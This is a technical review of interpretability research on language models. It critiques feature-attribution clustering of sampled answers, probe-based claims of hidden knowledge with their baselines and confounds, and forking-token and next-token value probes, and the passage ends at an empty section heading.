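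Suppose a "snowy weather" feature has an effect of 1.2 on " hot" and 0.2 on " chocolate". Its entry for "hot chocolate" is the average, 0.7. If the two effects were 0.5 and −0.5, the entry would be zero, and the feature would look irrelevant. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) sums over the tokens instead, and its target is the candidate's total log probability, which matches the usual likelihood score. Cho and colleagues would get the same result by summing or averaging, because they then divide each vector by the root mean square of its entries. This removes any factor shared by all the entries, including the overall strength of the prefix's influence on the answer.

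### How the clustering works

The next step is to group the answers into clusters. Few clusters give a simple summary but lump different answers together, while many clusters describe the answers closely but summarise little. Cho and colleagues balance the two by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = H(C) + \beta\left[\gamma D^{(e)} + (1-\gamma) D^{(a)}\right]$$

The first term is the entropy of the clusters, $H(C) = -\sum_k \bar{P}_k \log \bar{P}_k$, where $\bar{P}_k$ is cluster $k$'s share of the total weight. It is zero for a single cluster and 0.69 for two equal ones. $D^{(e)}$ and $D^{(a)}$ measure the spread within clusters:

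$$D^{(e)} = \sum_n w_n \lVert e_n - \mu^{(e)}_{c(n)} \rVert_2^2 \qquad D^{(a)} = \sum_n w_n \lVert a_n - \mu^{(a)}_{c(n)} \rVert_1$$

In these formulas, $w_n$ is answer $n$'s share of the total weight, $c(n)$ is its cluster, and the two $\mu$ are the cluster's centres for meaning and attribution. For meaning, the centre is the weighted mean, and the distance is the sum of squared differences. For attribution, the centre is the weighted median of each entry, and the distance is the sum of absolute differences, so a few extreme entries matter less. A higher $\beta$ penalizes spread more and so produces more clusters, while $\gamma$ sets the weight of meaning relative to attribution.

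The program starts with one cluster and alternates between assigning answers to clusters and recomputing the centres. After each round, it splits a cluster if that would reduce the weighted spread by more than it increases the entropy, and dissolves a cluster if that would reduce the entropy by more than it increases the weighted spread. For example, splitting all the answers in half has to reduce the weighted spread by at least 0.69. The loss never rises, but the program may not find the best solution.

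At $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the clusters mostly reflect attribution, even though this $\gamma$ weights meaning and attribution equally. The average spread is 0.18 for meaning and 9.15 for attribution, so meaning contributes only about 2% of the combined figure.

### Style before artist

One of the prompts was "Who sang the song 'If god was one of us?'". The model made up many different artists. At $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the answers formed three clusters:

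| Cluster | An artist named in it |
|---|---|
| Solo artist, with the song title in bold | Gloria Gaynor |
| Band or group, with further description | The Highwaymen |
| Plain song title, without bold | Dusty Springfield |

The artists varied widely within each cluster, so the clusters followed the style of the answer more than the artist it named. There were five clusters at $\beta = 0.75$ and nine at $\beta = 1$.

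Cho and colleagues compared the finer clusters with the coarser ones by subtracting the average centre at each setting and listing the 100 largest features that remained. They measured overlap with the Jaccard similarity, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. The band cluster had a similarity of 0.79 (about 88 shared features) with a finer cluster that listed a supergroup's members, and 0.65 with another that described a band's genre. Most clusters found at the same $\beta$ had a similarity below 0.5.

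The weights probably explain part of this result. Before any division, the spread in meaning averages about 0.26 across all the questions. Even at $\beta = 1$, removing all of that spread would lower the loss by only 0.13, far less than the 0.69 that an even split adds, so the large splits must have come from differences in attribution.

Averaging over tokens may be one reason attributions follow style. In "The song 'If God Was One of Us' was performed by Gloria Gaynor", the name takes up only the last few tokens, so it has little influence on the average. Bold type adds tokens and changes the context for every later token.

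The prefix activations are identical for all 500 answers, but their estimated effect on the words differs from answer to answer. Cho and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that successive splits activate distinct neural pathways.

### Do meaning and attribution give the same groups?

For comparison, Cho and colleagues grouped the same answers with K-means, a standard clustering method, using either meaning alone or attribution alone. They chose the number of clusters that brought the entropy closest to the joint method's. The joint method had the lowest combined spread in 94% of the comparisons.

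This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the combined spread is part of what the joint method minimises, and K-means doesn't minimise it. In one setting, the joint method left all the answers in a single cluster, with an attribution spread of 18.85. K-means on attributions divided them into clusters and still had a spread of 45.08. Dividing answers by attribution ought to reduce the spread, so much of the gap probably comes from how the methods choose their centres. K-means uses means, which can give a larger average distance than medians. For example, if a feature has a value of 1 in one answer out of ten and 0 in the rest, the average distance is 0.10 from the median and 0.18 from the mean. The joint method also did worse than K-means on attributions in four of nine settings with Gemma3-4B, a smaller model from Google.

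Comparing the two K-means versions with each other says more about the question, because they use the same algorithm. At an entropy of 1.83, equivalent to about six equal clusters, they gave these results:

| Answers grouped by | Spread in meaning | Spread in attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 0.13 | 42.07 |
| Attribution | 0.18 | 29.48 |

Grouping answers by meaning leaves 43% more spread in attribution than grouping them by attribution does. When the meaning clusters became finer, with entropy rising from 0.59 to 1.83, the attribution spread within them fell by 18%, from 51.40 to 42.07. Answers with similar meanings therefore tend to have somewhat more similar attributions, but meaning is a poor substitute for measuring attributions directly.

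### Can one answer's features steer the others?

Attributions are estimates, so Cho and colleagues also changed the features and measured the effect. From each cluster they took the medoid, the answer closest to the centre, and selected the 5 or 10 features with the largest attributions for it. They then scaled those features at their exact positions in the prefix. A strength of −1 sets a feature with a positive attribution to zero, and +1 doubles its activation. Features with negative attributions change in the opposite direction.

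If the attributions are right, greater strength should raise the logits of the cluster's answers. Cho and colleagues tested this on ten answers per cluster and calculated the rank correlation between strength and effect. They compared the medoid's features with those of a random answer from the same cluster, and with those of medoids from clusters based on meaning alone. The ranges cover nine combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$:

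| Features taken from | Rank correlation | Logit change at −1 | Logit change at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medoid of a joint cluster | 0.20 to 0.35 | −2.16 to −0.91 | 0.28 to 0.63 |
| Random answer in a joint cluster | 0.10 to 0.22 | −1.38 to −0.92 | 0.07 to 0.27 |
| Medoid of a meaning-only cluster | −0.13 to 0.05 | −0.84 to 0.01 | −0.87 to −0.44 |

The last row is the best evidence that answers with the same meaning can depend on different features. Features that mattered for one answer had no consistent effect on other answers with similar meanings.

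One example shows how much the wording can matter. Two answers in the same cluster began "not a widely recognized or officially documented show" and "not a well-known or". Doubling the first answer's features raised the logits of ten other answers in the cluster by 0.239 on average, and removing them lowered the logits by 0.228. Doubling the second answer's features had almost no effect (−0.011), and removing them raised the logits by 0.258.

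The correlations for the joint clusters are modest, and two features of the test make them easier to obtain. The clustering puts answers with similar attributions together, so features that matter for one should matter for the rest, provided that the estimates are roughly right. The test thus checks the estimates more than it checks the clusters. It also compares an answer's tokens with the whole vocabulary, not with the answers in other clusters. A feature such as "a drink comes next", which helps every drink equally, could pass. (The failure of the meaning-only clusters is some evidence against this, because such a feature should have worked there too.)

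The results also vary a lot between models and datasets. On Qwen3-4B, with the same kind of questions, medoids gave correlations of 0.68 to 0.84 when the selection included features of both signs, but a random answer from the same cluster did just as well. Cho and colleagues explain that answers in one cluster shared 93% of their top 5 features and 95% of their top 10. One wording can therefore be enough if the researcher already knows which other answers belong in its cluster.

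On 209 questions from MMLU, the medoids' correlations were 0.31 to 0.52 for Qwen3-4B but −0.04 to 0.08 for Qwen3-8B. Steering Qwen3-8B with a strength of −1 raised the answers' logits by about 4 to 5, although it should have lowered them. Cho and colleagues call this result less decisive than the clustering, but it looks more like the steering test failed on that model and dataset.

The linear estimate may be partly responsible, because the test removes or doubles several features at once. The attributions also leave out effects that reach the output through other features, and a transcoder only approximates its MLP. Cho and colleagues caution that a successful intervention doesn't show that the selected features are the only ones that could explain the answers.

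### Attribution drifts along an answer

Averaging over an answer makes the most sense if its tokens depend on the prefix in similar ways. Cho and colleagues checked this on Qwen3-4B by computing a separate attribution vector for every token. The total size of the attributions was largest at the first one or two tokens, then declined slowly, and was still more than half its peak at position 31.

The set of features that mattered changed faster. Neighbouring tokens had similar attributions, but the similarity faded with distance. Two tokens more than about 10 apart in the same answer shared no more top features than tokens from different answers to the same question. By the other measure, the sum of absolute differences, tokens in the same answer stopped being more similar than tokens from different answers after about 13 tokens. An average over 20 tokens can therefore combine quite different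 attribution patterns.

Even so, the average seems to keep useful information. Steering with the top 10 features from the whole answer changed the logits by −0.093 at a strength of −1 and by 0.232 at +1. Features chosen from the first token, the last token or the first five tokens had smaller effects in the same directions.

The answer's own earlier tokens also gain influence as the answer grows. When Cho and colleagues included them as possible sources, the prefix dominated at first, the two were about equal around position 25, and by position 30 the prefix accounted for 45% of the attribution and the earlier answer tokens for 55%. The main experiment stopped at 20 tokens, so it mostly avoided this range. For longer answers, a vector that covers only the prefix would miss more than half of the attribution at later positions.

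Something similar happened when Qwen3-0.6B solved mathematics problems step by step. Steering features from the first reasoning step had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the effect on the second step, and the correlation fell to 0.27 by the twelfth. Correlations for features from later steps were mostly close to zero.

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) measured how much attributions depend on whether the answer's earlier tokens count as possible causes. On prompts from Natural Questions, a dataset of search queries, those tokens received 29% of the total attribution on average. The question received 25%, the system prompt 10%, and the tokens that mark the chat format the remaining 36%. Holding the earlier answer tokens fixed and attributing the answer only to the prompt also changed how the prompt tokens ranked. The new ranking had a rank correlation of 0.63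 with the old one, and only about half of the top five tokens stayed the same.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) describes a method that takes the attribution given to earlier answer tokens and reassigns it to the prompt. Suppose " chocolate" gets 70% of its attribution from " hot", 10% from "snow" and 20% from "cup", while " hot" gets 60% from "snow" and 40% from "cup". Adding the indirect share of "snow" through " hot" to its direct 10% gives 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.52. Across several models and datasets, the method improved the measured quality of attributions by up to 40% on average. It sets negative attributions to zero to keep the shares positive, so it can't show that a word counted against an answer.

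Whether to trace credit through " hot" depends on what the researcher wants to explain. Tracing it helps explain how a generated text arrived at " chocolate". When a candidate's likelihood is being explained, teacher forcing supplies " hot", and the sum already includes a term for how likely " hot" was. Adding the traced credit for " chocolate" would therefore count the influence of "snow" on " hot" twice.

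### Different attributions don't prove different mechanisms

Two answers can have different attributions even if the model produces both in the same way. Evidence on this comes from studies of circuits, which are sets of components and connections that together reproduce a behaviour. The evidence is indirect because these studies vary the prompt instead of the continuation.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found circuits for several versions of the same task, such as sentences about two people or three. A circuit found on one version worked on another in fewer than half of the pairs tested. In some pairs, neither circuit explained the model's behaviour on the other's version. The study treats this as evidence that one task can involve several mechanisms.

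The search for circuits also introduces some variation. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the instructions in prompts that ask a model to rate text. In one test on Qwen2.5-7B, the connections in the circuits found before and after rewording had a Jaccard similarity of 74.9%. Circuits from two halves of the same data reached only 65% to 70%, so the rewording changed the circuit no more than a new sample would have. Cho and colleagues compare tokens with those of random answers, but a split-half baseline would also help show which differences between clusters are more than noise.

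Circuits for paraphrased prompts can also share connections. *Query Circuits* (2025) found circuits of up to 500 connections for different phrasings of one prompt, and 66 connections appeared in all of them.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) goes further and argues that circuits with different parts can be functionally interchangeable. A search may then return a different circuit for each set of inputs even though the circuits all do the same job. The paper calls this phantom specialization. It leaves open whether this also happens with circuits made of sparse features, the units Cho and colleagues use. A direct test would be to keep only the features that rank highest for "cocoa", set the others to their average values, and check whether "hot chocolate" stays as likely as before.

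## Do a candidate's activations rank it better than the model's own probabilities do?

The attributions so far explain the probability a model gives each candidate. Researchers can instead rank the candidates by applying a probe to the model's activations for each one. If the probe ranks them correctly more often than the probabilities do, the activations contain information about the correct answer that the output doesn't reflect. Gekhman and colleagues call this hidden knowledge.

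In an early version of the idea, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for a direction in the activations that separates true answers from false ones (*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*). Their method uses contrast pairs, such as a question followed by "yes" and the same question followed by "no". It needs no labels for which answers are correct, as *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) notes. Later studies often trained probes on labelled statements instead. Gekhman and colleagues object that such a probe may only detect the model's uncertainty, and that recognising a wrong answer isn't the same as knowing the right one.

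### Counting the pairs in the right order

In *Inside-Out*, they therefore measure knowledge one question at a time. For a given question, knowledge $K$ is the share of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, that a score puts in the right order:

$$K = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } S(a) > S(\tilde{a})}{\text{number of all pairs } (a, \tilde{a})}$$

Here $a$ is a correct answer, $\tilde{a}$ is an incorrect one, and $S$ is any score computed from the model. $K$ is a pairwise AUC within a single question, except that ties count as failures. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, while internal scores can also use activations. By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge if some internal score has a significantly higher average $K$ than every external score.

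The three external scores were the likelihood of the answer, the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and P(True). For P(True), the model is given a question and a proposed answer, with instructions to reply "A" if the answer is correct and "B" if it isn't. The score is the probability of "A" divided by the combined probability of "A" and "B". The internal score came from a linear probe on an activation computed from the question and answer together.

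The question about the maker of the Volvo B58 had two correct candidates, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs. The likelihood ranked "Volvo" ahead of three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" ahead of none, so $K$ was 3/8. $K$ was 2/8 for the geometric mean, 5/8 for P(True) and 8/8 for the probe.

Gekhman and colleagues ran the full test on the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, using about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they took one greedy answer and 1,000 random samples from each model. They added the true answer from their database if it was missing, which happened on 64% of questions. A fourth model judged which answers were correct.

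They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions, all of which the model had answered correctly. Each came with the correct answer and a wrong one sampled at a high temperature (a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common). This forces the probe to distinguish between answers to the same question. A probe trained on whatever the model answers might only learn which questions are easy.

The probe had the highest average $K$ in all 12 combinations of model and question type. On average, its $K$ was 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of P(True), which was always the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama.

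### Right answers that the model never sampled

On 56% of questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it in any sample. That falls to 7.2% if we also require the true answer to have a likelihood below 1%. The model may still produce such an answer on rare occasions, since an answer with a probability of 0.1% has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 samples.

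Gekhman and colleagues also used the probe to pick one answer per question from the samples. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly:

| How the answer was picked | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Most frequent sample | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Highest likelihood | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Probe | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
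| Probe, with the true answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

The probe beat greedy decoding by 2.5 percentage points (12% in relative terms) and ranking by likelihood by 1.4 points. Adding the true answer to the candidates raised the relative gain to 53%, but this requires already knowing the answer.

Gemma had the largest gap in $K$ but the smallest gain from picking the top-ranked answer. This is possible because $K$ counts every pair, while picking depends only on which answer ranks first. If there are 100 wrong answers, moving the correct one from 60th place to 5th raises $K$ from 0.41 to 0.96 without changing the top answer. The comparison doesn't include picking by P(True), so it doesn't show whether the probe picks better answers than the model would if prompted to check them.

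The probe uses an activation that the model computes after processing the whole answer, whereas the likelihood measures how likely the model is to produce the answer from the question alone. This gives the probe an advantage unrelated to hidden knowledge, since recognising "Volvo Buses" may be easier than recalling it. P(True) has the same advantage because its prompt includes the answer, so comparing the probe with P(True) is fairer. For Llama, the gap between the probe and P(True) is considerably smaller than the gap between the probe and either likelihood score.

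### A model that always says yes

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) argue that much of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the model's output logits. They gave models premises and a proposed conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed, YES or NO. The 600 valid conclusions came from 30 argument structures, each written out for 20 subjects. Each valid conclusion had an invalid version, or foil, that differed by a single edit, usually a negation.

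Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 conclusions, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A linear probe on its activations told valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, but the difference between the YES and NO logits had an AUC of 0.887 without any training. The probe's result is therefore weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than the model's 50% accuracy would suggest.

The model output YES every time because the logit difference was always above zero, on average by 4.6 standard deviations. In a made-up example, the difference is 3.6 for a valid conclusion and 2.2 for its foil. The valid conclusion ranks higher, but the model outputs YES for both. Raising the threshold from zero to 2.93, the average threshold in the experiment, would make both answers correct. Villuri and colleagues fitted the threshold on 29 structures, tested it on the 30th, and repeated this for every structure.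 Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. Using the median logit difference as the threshold did equally well without any labels, though it relied on knowing that half the conclusions were valid.

Putting four worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy to about the same level. The average logit difference fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, while its AUC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893, so the examples mostly fixed the threshold problem. Letting the model reason at length helped more, raising accuracy to 90.2%.

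In larger models, the probe had little left to add:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the free answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy if only YES or NO is possible | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the logit difference | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage in AUC | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

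(The last row uses unrounded values.) The 8B model's free answers got worse for an unrelated reason: 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO. Its probe's advantage of 0.008 is barely distinguishable from zero. Some advantage remains, however, since the probe correctly classified 63.4% of the 82 conclusions that the 4B model judged wrongly.

The threshold also explains much of the models' sensitivity to the prompt. Villuri and colleagues tried 90 combinations of model, phrasing, answer words and option order. Accuracy was lower when the average logit difference was further from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. The AUC of the logit difference varied much less than accuracy.

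### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent?

If a model's answers carry no information about what is correct, comparing the logit difference with a probe suggests one of three diagnoses:

| Diagnosis | Logit difference | Probe | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | Ranks well | Ranks well | A different threshold |
| Concealed | Near chance | Ranks well | Access to the activations |
| Absent | Near chance | Near chance | Neither of these |

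Qwen3-0.6B was mostly miscalibrated and showed a little concealment. "Absent" is the least well supported of the three labels, because a linear probe can miss information that the model stores in another form.

In one case not covered by the table, the prompt asked for "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" otherwise. With one order of the options, the 4B model's logit difference had an AUC of 0.03, which means it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly but in reverse. Reversing the sign would fix this, but changing the threshold would not.

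Villuri and colleagues then tested the diagnoses on a task in which the candidate alone gives no information about whether it is correct. An ant starts at the origin and makes several moves, and the candidate gives its final position. For example, if the ant moves three units left and two up, the correct answer is (−3, 2). Each foil is the correct final position of another path with the same number of moves, so the correct and incorrect candidates contain exactly the same positions overall. A probe given only the candidate had an AUC of 0.500.

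Qwen3-0.6B again said YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the logit difference had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe had 0.581, so Villuri and colleagues concluded that the information was absent. On paths of two or three moves, the logit difference had an AUC of 0.587 and the probe had 0.704.

The result on short paths fits the paper's thesis less well than the result on logic. Measured from the guessing score of 0.5, the logit difference had 83% of the probe's advantage on the logic task but only 43% on short paths. The short-path task, which had the strictest control on surface cues, also showed the largest gap between activations and output, 0.118. This result comes from one small model on a task it could barely do, but it's a reason not to assume that the output always contains most of the information.

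### What a candidate probe has to beat

Before crediting a probe's score to hidden knowledge, researchers have to rule out simpler sources of the same score. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, suggests placing the score between a floor, which is what a limited part of the input can already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

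A probe score of 0.6 gives a $U$ of 0.25 if the floor is 0.5 and the ceiling is 0.9, but about 0.83 if the floor is 0.1 and the ceiling is 0.7. Garg rechecked four well-known probing studies against a floor based on the input text. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the text largely explained others.

The most obvious floor for a candidate probe is its score on the candidate without the prefix. In the snow example, we would record the activations for "hot chocolate" without the sentence about the snow. Villuri and colleagues did the equivalent by removing the premises, and the probe's AUC fell from 0.962 to 0.817. With the premises of a different argument, it was 0.828. Much of the signal was therefore in the conclusion, perhaps because a negated sentence often sounds less plausible. When the foil used the same words but swapped who did what, the AUC was 0.915 with the premises and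 0.592 without them. With a ceiling of 1, $U$ is 0.79 in both cases, so the premises seem to matter about equally once we allow for the different floors.

Surface features of an answer can be enough to tell whether it is correct. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on six such features, including length, hedging and the number of negations, without showing it the question. Its AUC was 0.715 on TruthfulQA, mostly because of negation, and 0.973 on HaluEval QA, where wrong answers averaged 11.2 words and correct ones 2.3. A probe with an AUC of 0.95 on HaluEval might have learned only to detect length. Removing the TruthfulQA pairs whose surface features most revealed the correct answer left 476 of 790 pairs and lowered the classifier's AUC to 0.528.

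When models wrote their own conclusions, Villuri and colleagues found that ten visible features predicted correctness better than the activations did. Under a strict definition of correctness, the AUC for the 4B model was 0.947 with the visible features and 0.818 with the activations. Many wrong answers were fragments or unfinished sentences, which made them easy to recognize from the text. Kirin's *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that runs its layers several times per token. Picking finished answers with a probe beat picking at random, but surface features did about as well.

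The correctness labels can create the same problem. If a program marks an answer correct because it contains certain keywords, a probe can succeed by detecting those keywords. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) compares labelling methods and advises against relying on word overlap. Gekhman and colleagues had a model judge the answers and estimated from a manual check that it was more than 99% accurate. Exact matching would have missed 60% to 81% of the correct answers, depending on the type of question.

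Shuffling the labels and retraining the probe shows how high it can score by chance. Villuri and colleagues shuffled the labels within each argument structure, and the probe trained on the real labels scored far higher (p ≤ 0.001). This control doesn't rule out surface cues, because a probe that only detects the word "not" would also beat its shuffled version.

Splitting the data badly can also inflate a score. Each of the 30 arguments appears in 20 versions, so a random split would put versions of the same argument in both the training and the test data. Holding out whole structures prevents this. Kirin reports making this kind of mistake in earlier work. It also reports a second mistake there, in which a program that compared two candidates had always seen the better one first during testing and had learned to favour whichever came first. Scoring both orders fixes the second problem, as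 does using a score of the form $w \cdot (h_A - h_B)$, which changes sign when the candidates are swapped.

Differences between questions can also make a probe look better than it is, as the centring example showed. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations improved the prediction of whether an answer would be correct by at most about 3 percentage points over features of the prompt. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) predicted one model's correctness from a different model's activations for the same question. On complete test sets, this worked about as well as using the model's own activations. On questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, a model's own activations were about 5% better for facts and no better for mathematics. Both studies predict success on a question and don't rank candidates, so $K$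 avoids this problem.

Finally, the probe has to beat the model's own logit difference. Ideally, the model's prompt should include some worked examples, since the probe was also given labelled examples. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses six when it computes P(True). To measure what a probe adds, researchers can train a second classifier on both the probe's score and the logit difference, as *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) does. If this classifier does no better than the logit difference alone, the probe added nothing. Even if it does better, the model may not use the information the probe found.

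### Does the challenge apply to *Inside-Out*?

A misplaced threshold can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because moving the threshold, like centring, doesn't change the order of the answers to a question. The repair that worked for Qwen3-0.6B would therefore leave $K$ unchanged.

*Inside-Out* also already contains the baseline that Villuri and colleagues ask for. P(True) compares only the letters "A" and "B", so it rises whenever their logit difference rises:

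$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_A - z_B)}}$$

Ranking by P(True) therefore gives the same order as ranking by the logit difference, and the probe beat it by 14% to 57%. Villuri and colleagues say earlier work omitted this baseline, which seems unfair to *Inside-Out*.

The threshold problem could still affect $K$ through rounding. For the Volvo question, P(True) was 0.980 for both "Volvo Buses" and the wrong answer "BMW Group", and $K$ counted the tie as a failure. Logit differences of 7 and 8 correspond to probabilities of 0.9991 and 0.9997, which both round to 1 in a common 16-bit format. If a model outputs "correct" for nearly every answer and the program stores probabilities in that format, different scores could become ties, which would lower $K$. Ranking by the logit difference in full precision would avoid this, but it is unclear whether the results would change much.

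Surface cues are a more serious concern. The probe may have partly learned what a properly written name looks like, because the correct answers in its training data matched the database's wording exactly, while the wrong ones were high-temperature samples. The true answers added to the test came from the same database, so such cues would help the probe on exactly the answers that the model never sampled. Short names leave less room for these cues than whole sentences do, and a linear probe trained on other questions can't have memorised who wrote each book. But Gekhman and colleagues report no test of the probe on the answer alone, or on the answer paired with a different question.

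The comparison also favours the probe because it was trained on 4,000 labelled answers, while the external scores used no labels. The definition of hidden knowledge requires an internal score to beat every external one, but the experiment tested only three. A classifier trained on the same labels, with the likelihood, P(True) and the answer's length as inputs, would be a stronger baseline.

The very small gap in the 8B model doesn't carry over to facts, either. Gemma, with 9 billion parameters, had the largest gap in *Inside-Out*. In the logic task, the prompt contains everything the model needs, whereas the model has to recall the maker of a bus from memory. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) also found a gap in accuracy, with probes trained on the correct option consistently outperforming the models' own answers. But that comparison doesn't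 by itself show whether the models ranked the options badly or were biased towards certain ones.

On balance, the challenge shows that a gap between a probe and a model's answers is weak evidence of hidden knowledge. *Inside-Out* made a better comparison, and its gap probably isn't a threshold error. It is still unclear how much of that gap comes from the wording of the answers.

### Other ways to reach the answer

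Hidden knowledge may also depend on how the researcher asks. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The study counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the text that precedes it in the article. It counted the fact as known only if the model could answer four differently worded questions about it. Two of these reversed the question, for example by asking which band played its first show at a certain club instead of where the band played its first show.

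GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but couldn't recall 25% to 33% without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had encoded but didn't directly know. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may be enough to recover knowledge that seems accessible only through activations. They didn't compare prompts with a probe on the same questions, so this is still a conjecture.

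Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, used models whose reasoning they could turn on and off. On one set of factual questions, reasoning nearly doubled the share that Qwen3-32B answered correctly at least once in 100 samples. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 20.6% of those questions correctly without reasoning, and 26.2% when they replaced its reasoning with meaningless text, "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Real reasoning helped more, mostly because the model wrote down related facts before it answered.

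## Does the model represent where a candidate will lead before the rest is written?

The probes in *Inside-Out* scored finished answers, but a candidate is often only the first token of a long text. The question is then whether the model's activations already reflect how that text will end. This information could be in the candidate's own activation, after the model has read the token, or in the prefix activations, before the model has read any candidate.

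### When one token changes the outcome

Llama-3.2 3B answered "3% loss" to a problem about the price of a book, although the correct answer was "3% profit". *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) traces the error largely to one token, "loss" in "we can calculate the loss as follows". The model could still have reached either answer before that token, but almost always reached the wrong one after it.

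They found the token with forking paths analysis, a method from Bigelow and colleagues (2025). A program goes back to each token of a text the model has written, tries the most probable alternatives there, and has the model finish the text several times from each. The final answers, weighted by the probabilities of the alternatives, give a distribution of outcomes for that position. A forking token is one where this distribution changes suddenly. Analysing one text this way takes millions of tokens.

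Reading the same distribution from an activation would take much less computation. Zur and colleagues trained linear probes to predict it from Llama's activations on ten problems. The probes had a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.11, where zero is a perfect prediction. Probes trained on a different model's activations (Gemma-2 2B) for the same text scored 0.19, and always predicting the most common answer scored 0.85. Most of the information therefore seems to be in the text, available to any capable model, with Llama's own activations adding a smaller amount. The test held out token positions rather than whole problems, which makes it easier.

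They then steered Llama towards the correct answer. This often worked before "loss" and almost never after it. Across the positions in this text, steering success had a correlation of 0.57 with the answer's probability without steering. Zur and colleagues conclude that a model is easiest to steer while it is still uncertain. But such a correlation would appear even if steering pushed equally hard everywhere. For example, adding 2 to the log odds raises a probability of 50% to 88%, but raises 1% only to 7%.

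### The value of a next token

Forking paths analysis finds the positions where the next token matters. Yang and colleagues asked whether activations also show which token is better. They define a candidate's value as the chance that the final answer is correct if the model continues from that candidate, measured relative to the average for its prefix.

The experiment used 500 maths problems that Qwen3-1.7B had solved in two to six of eight attempts. In one solution to each problem, the researchers picked a position where the model was unusually uncertain about the next token and took every token with a probability of at least 1% as a candidate. This gave 2,715 candidates. The model wrote 128 completions from each, almost 350,000 in all. A candidate's estimated value is the share of its completions with a correct final answer. The estimated values of the best and worst candidates at the same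 position differed by 7.3 percentage points on average.

The model's log probabilities were barely better than chance at predicting which token would lead to a correct answer, with a pairwise AUC of 50.9%. The best probe on candidate activations reached 58.7%, but the practical advantage was small. Its top candidate was on average 3.2 points worse than the best one available, compared with 3.6 points for a randomly picked candidate.

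### How much of the difference is noise?

An estimate from 128 completions has a sampling error. For a candidate with a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{128}} \approx 0.044$$

or 4.4 percentage points. The error in the difference between two such candidates is about 6.3 points. Suppose a prefix has five candidates, the median number, and all of them have a true value of 50%. Chance alone would put about 10 points between the highest and the lowest estimate, which is more than the 7.3 points that the study found. (If the true value were 10%, the figure would be about 6.) The average gap is therefore no evidence by itself that the candidates differ.

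To address this problem, Yang and colleagues simulated the experiment 5,000 times in an appendix, assuming that all candidates at a prefix have the same value. The real estimates varied more within prefixes than in any simulation. At least some of the differences in value between candidates are therefore real, but this test doesn't measure how large they are.

The pairwise AUC also excludes every pair whose estimates differ by less than 8 points, which leaves 729 of 5,515 pairs, from 199 of the 500 prefixes. For each remaining pair, Yang and colleagues calculate a probability of more than 90% (median 97%) that the candidate with the higher estimate really is better. But the calculation treats the candidates as unrelated, though tokens after the same prefix may usually have similar values. If the real differences between candidates had a standard deviation of 4 points, then at around 50% success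 and with an estimated gap of 8 points, the candidate with the higher estimate would be better only about 75% of the time.

Such errors lower a probe's measured score. If 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order, a measured score of 58.7% would correspond to a true score of about 62%. Noise in the values therefore can't explain why the probe scored above chance, but the search for the best probe might.

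### The best of many probes

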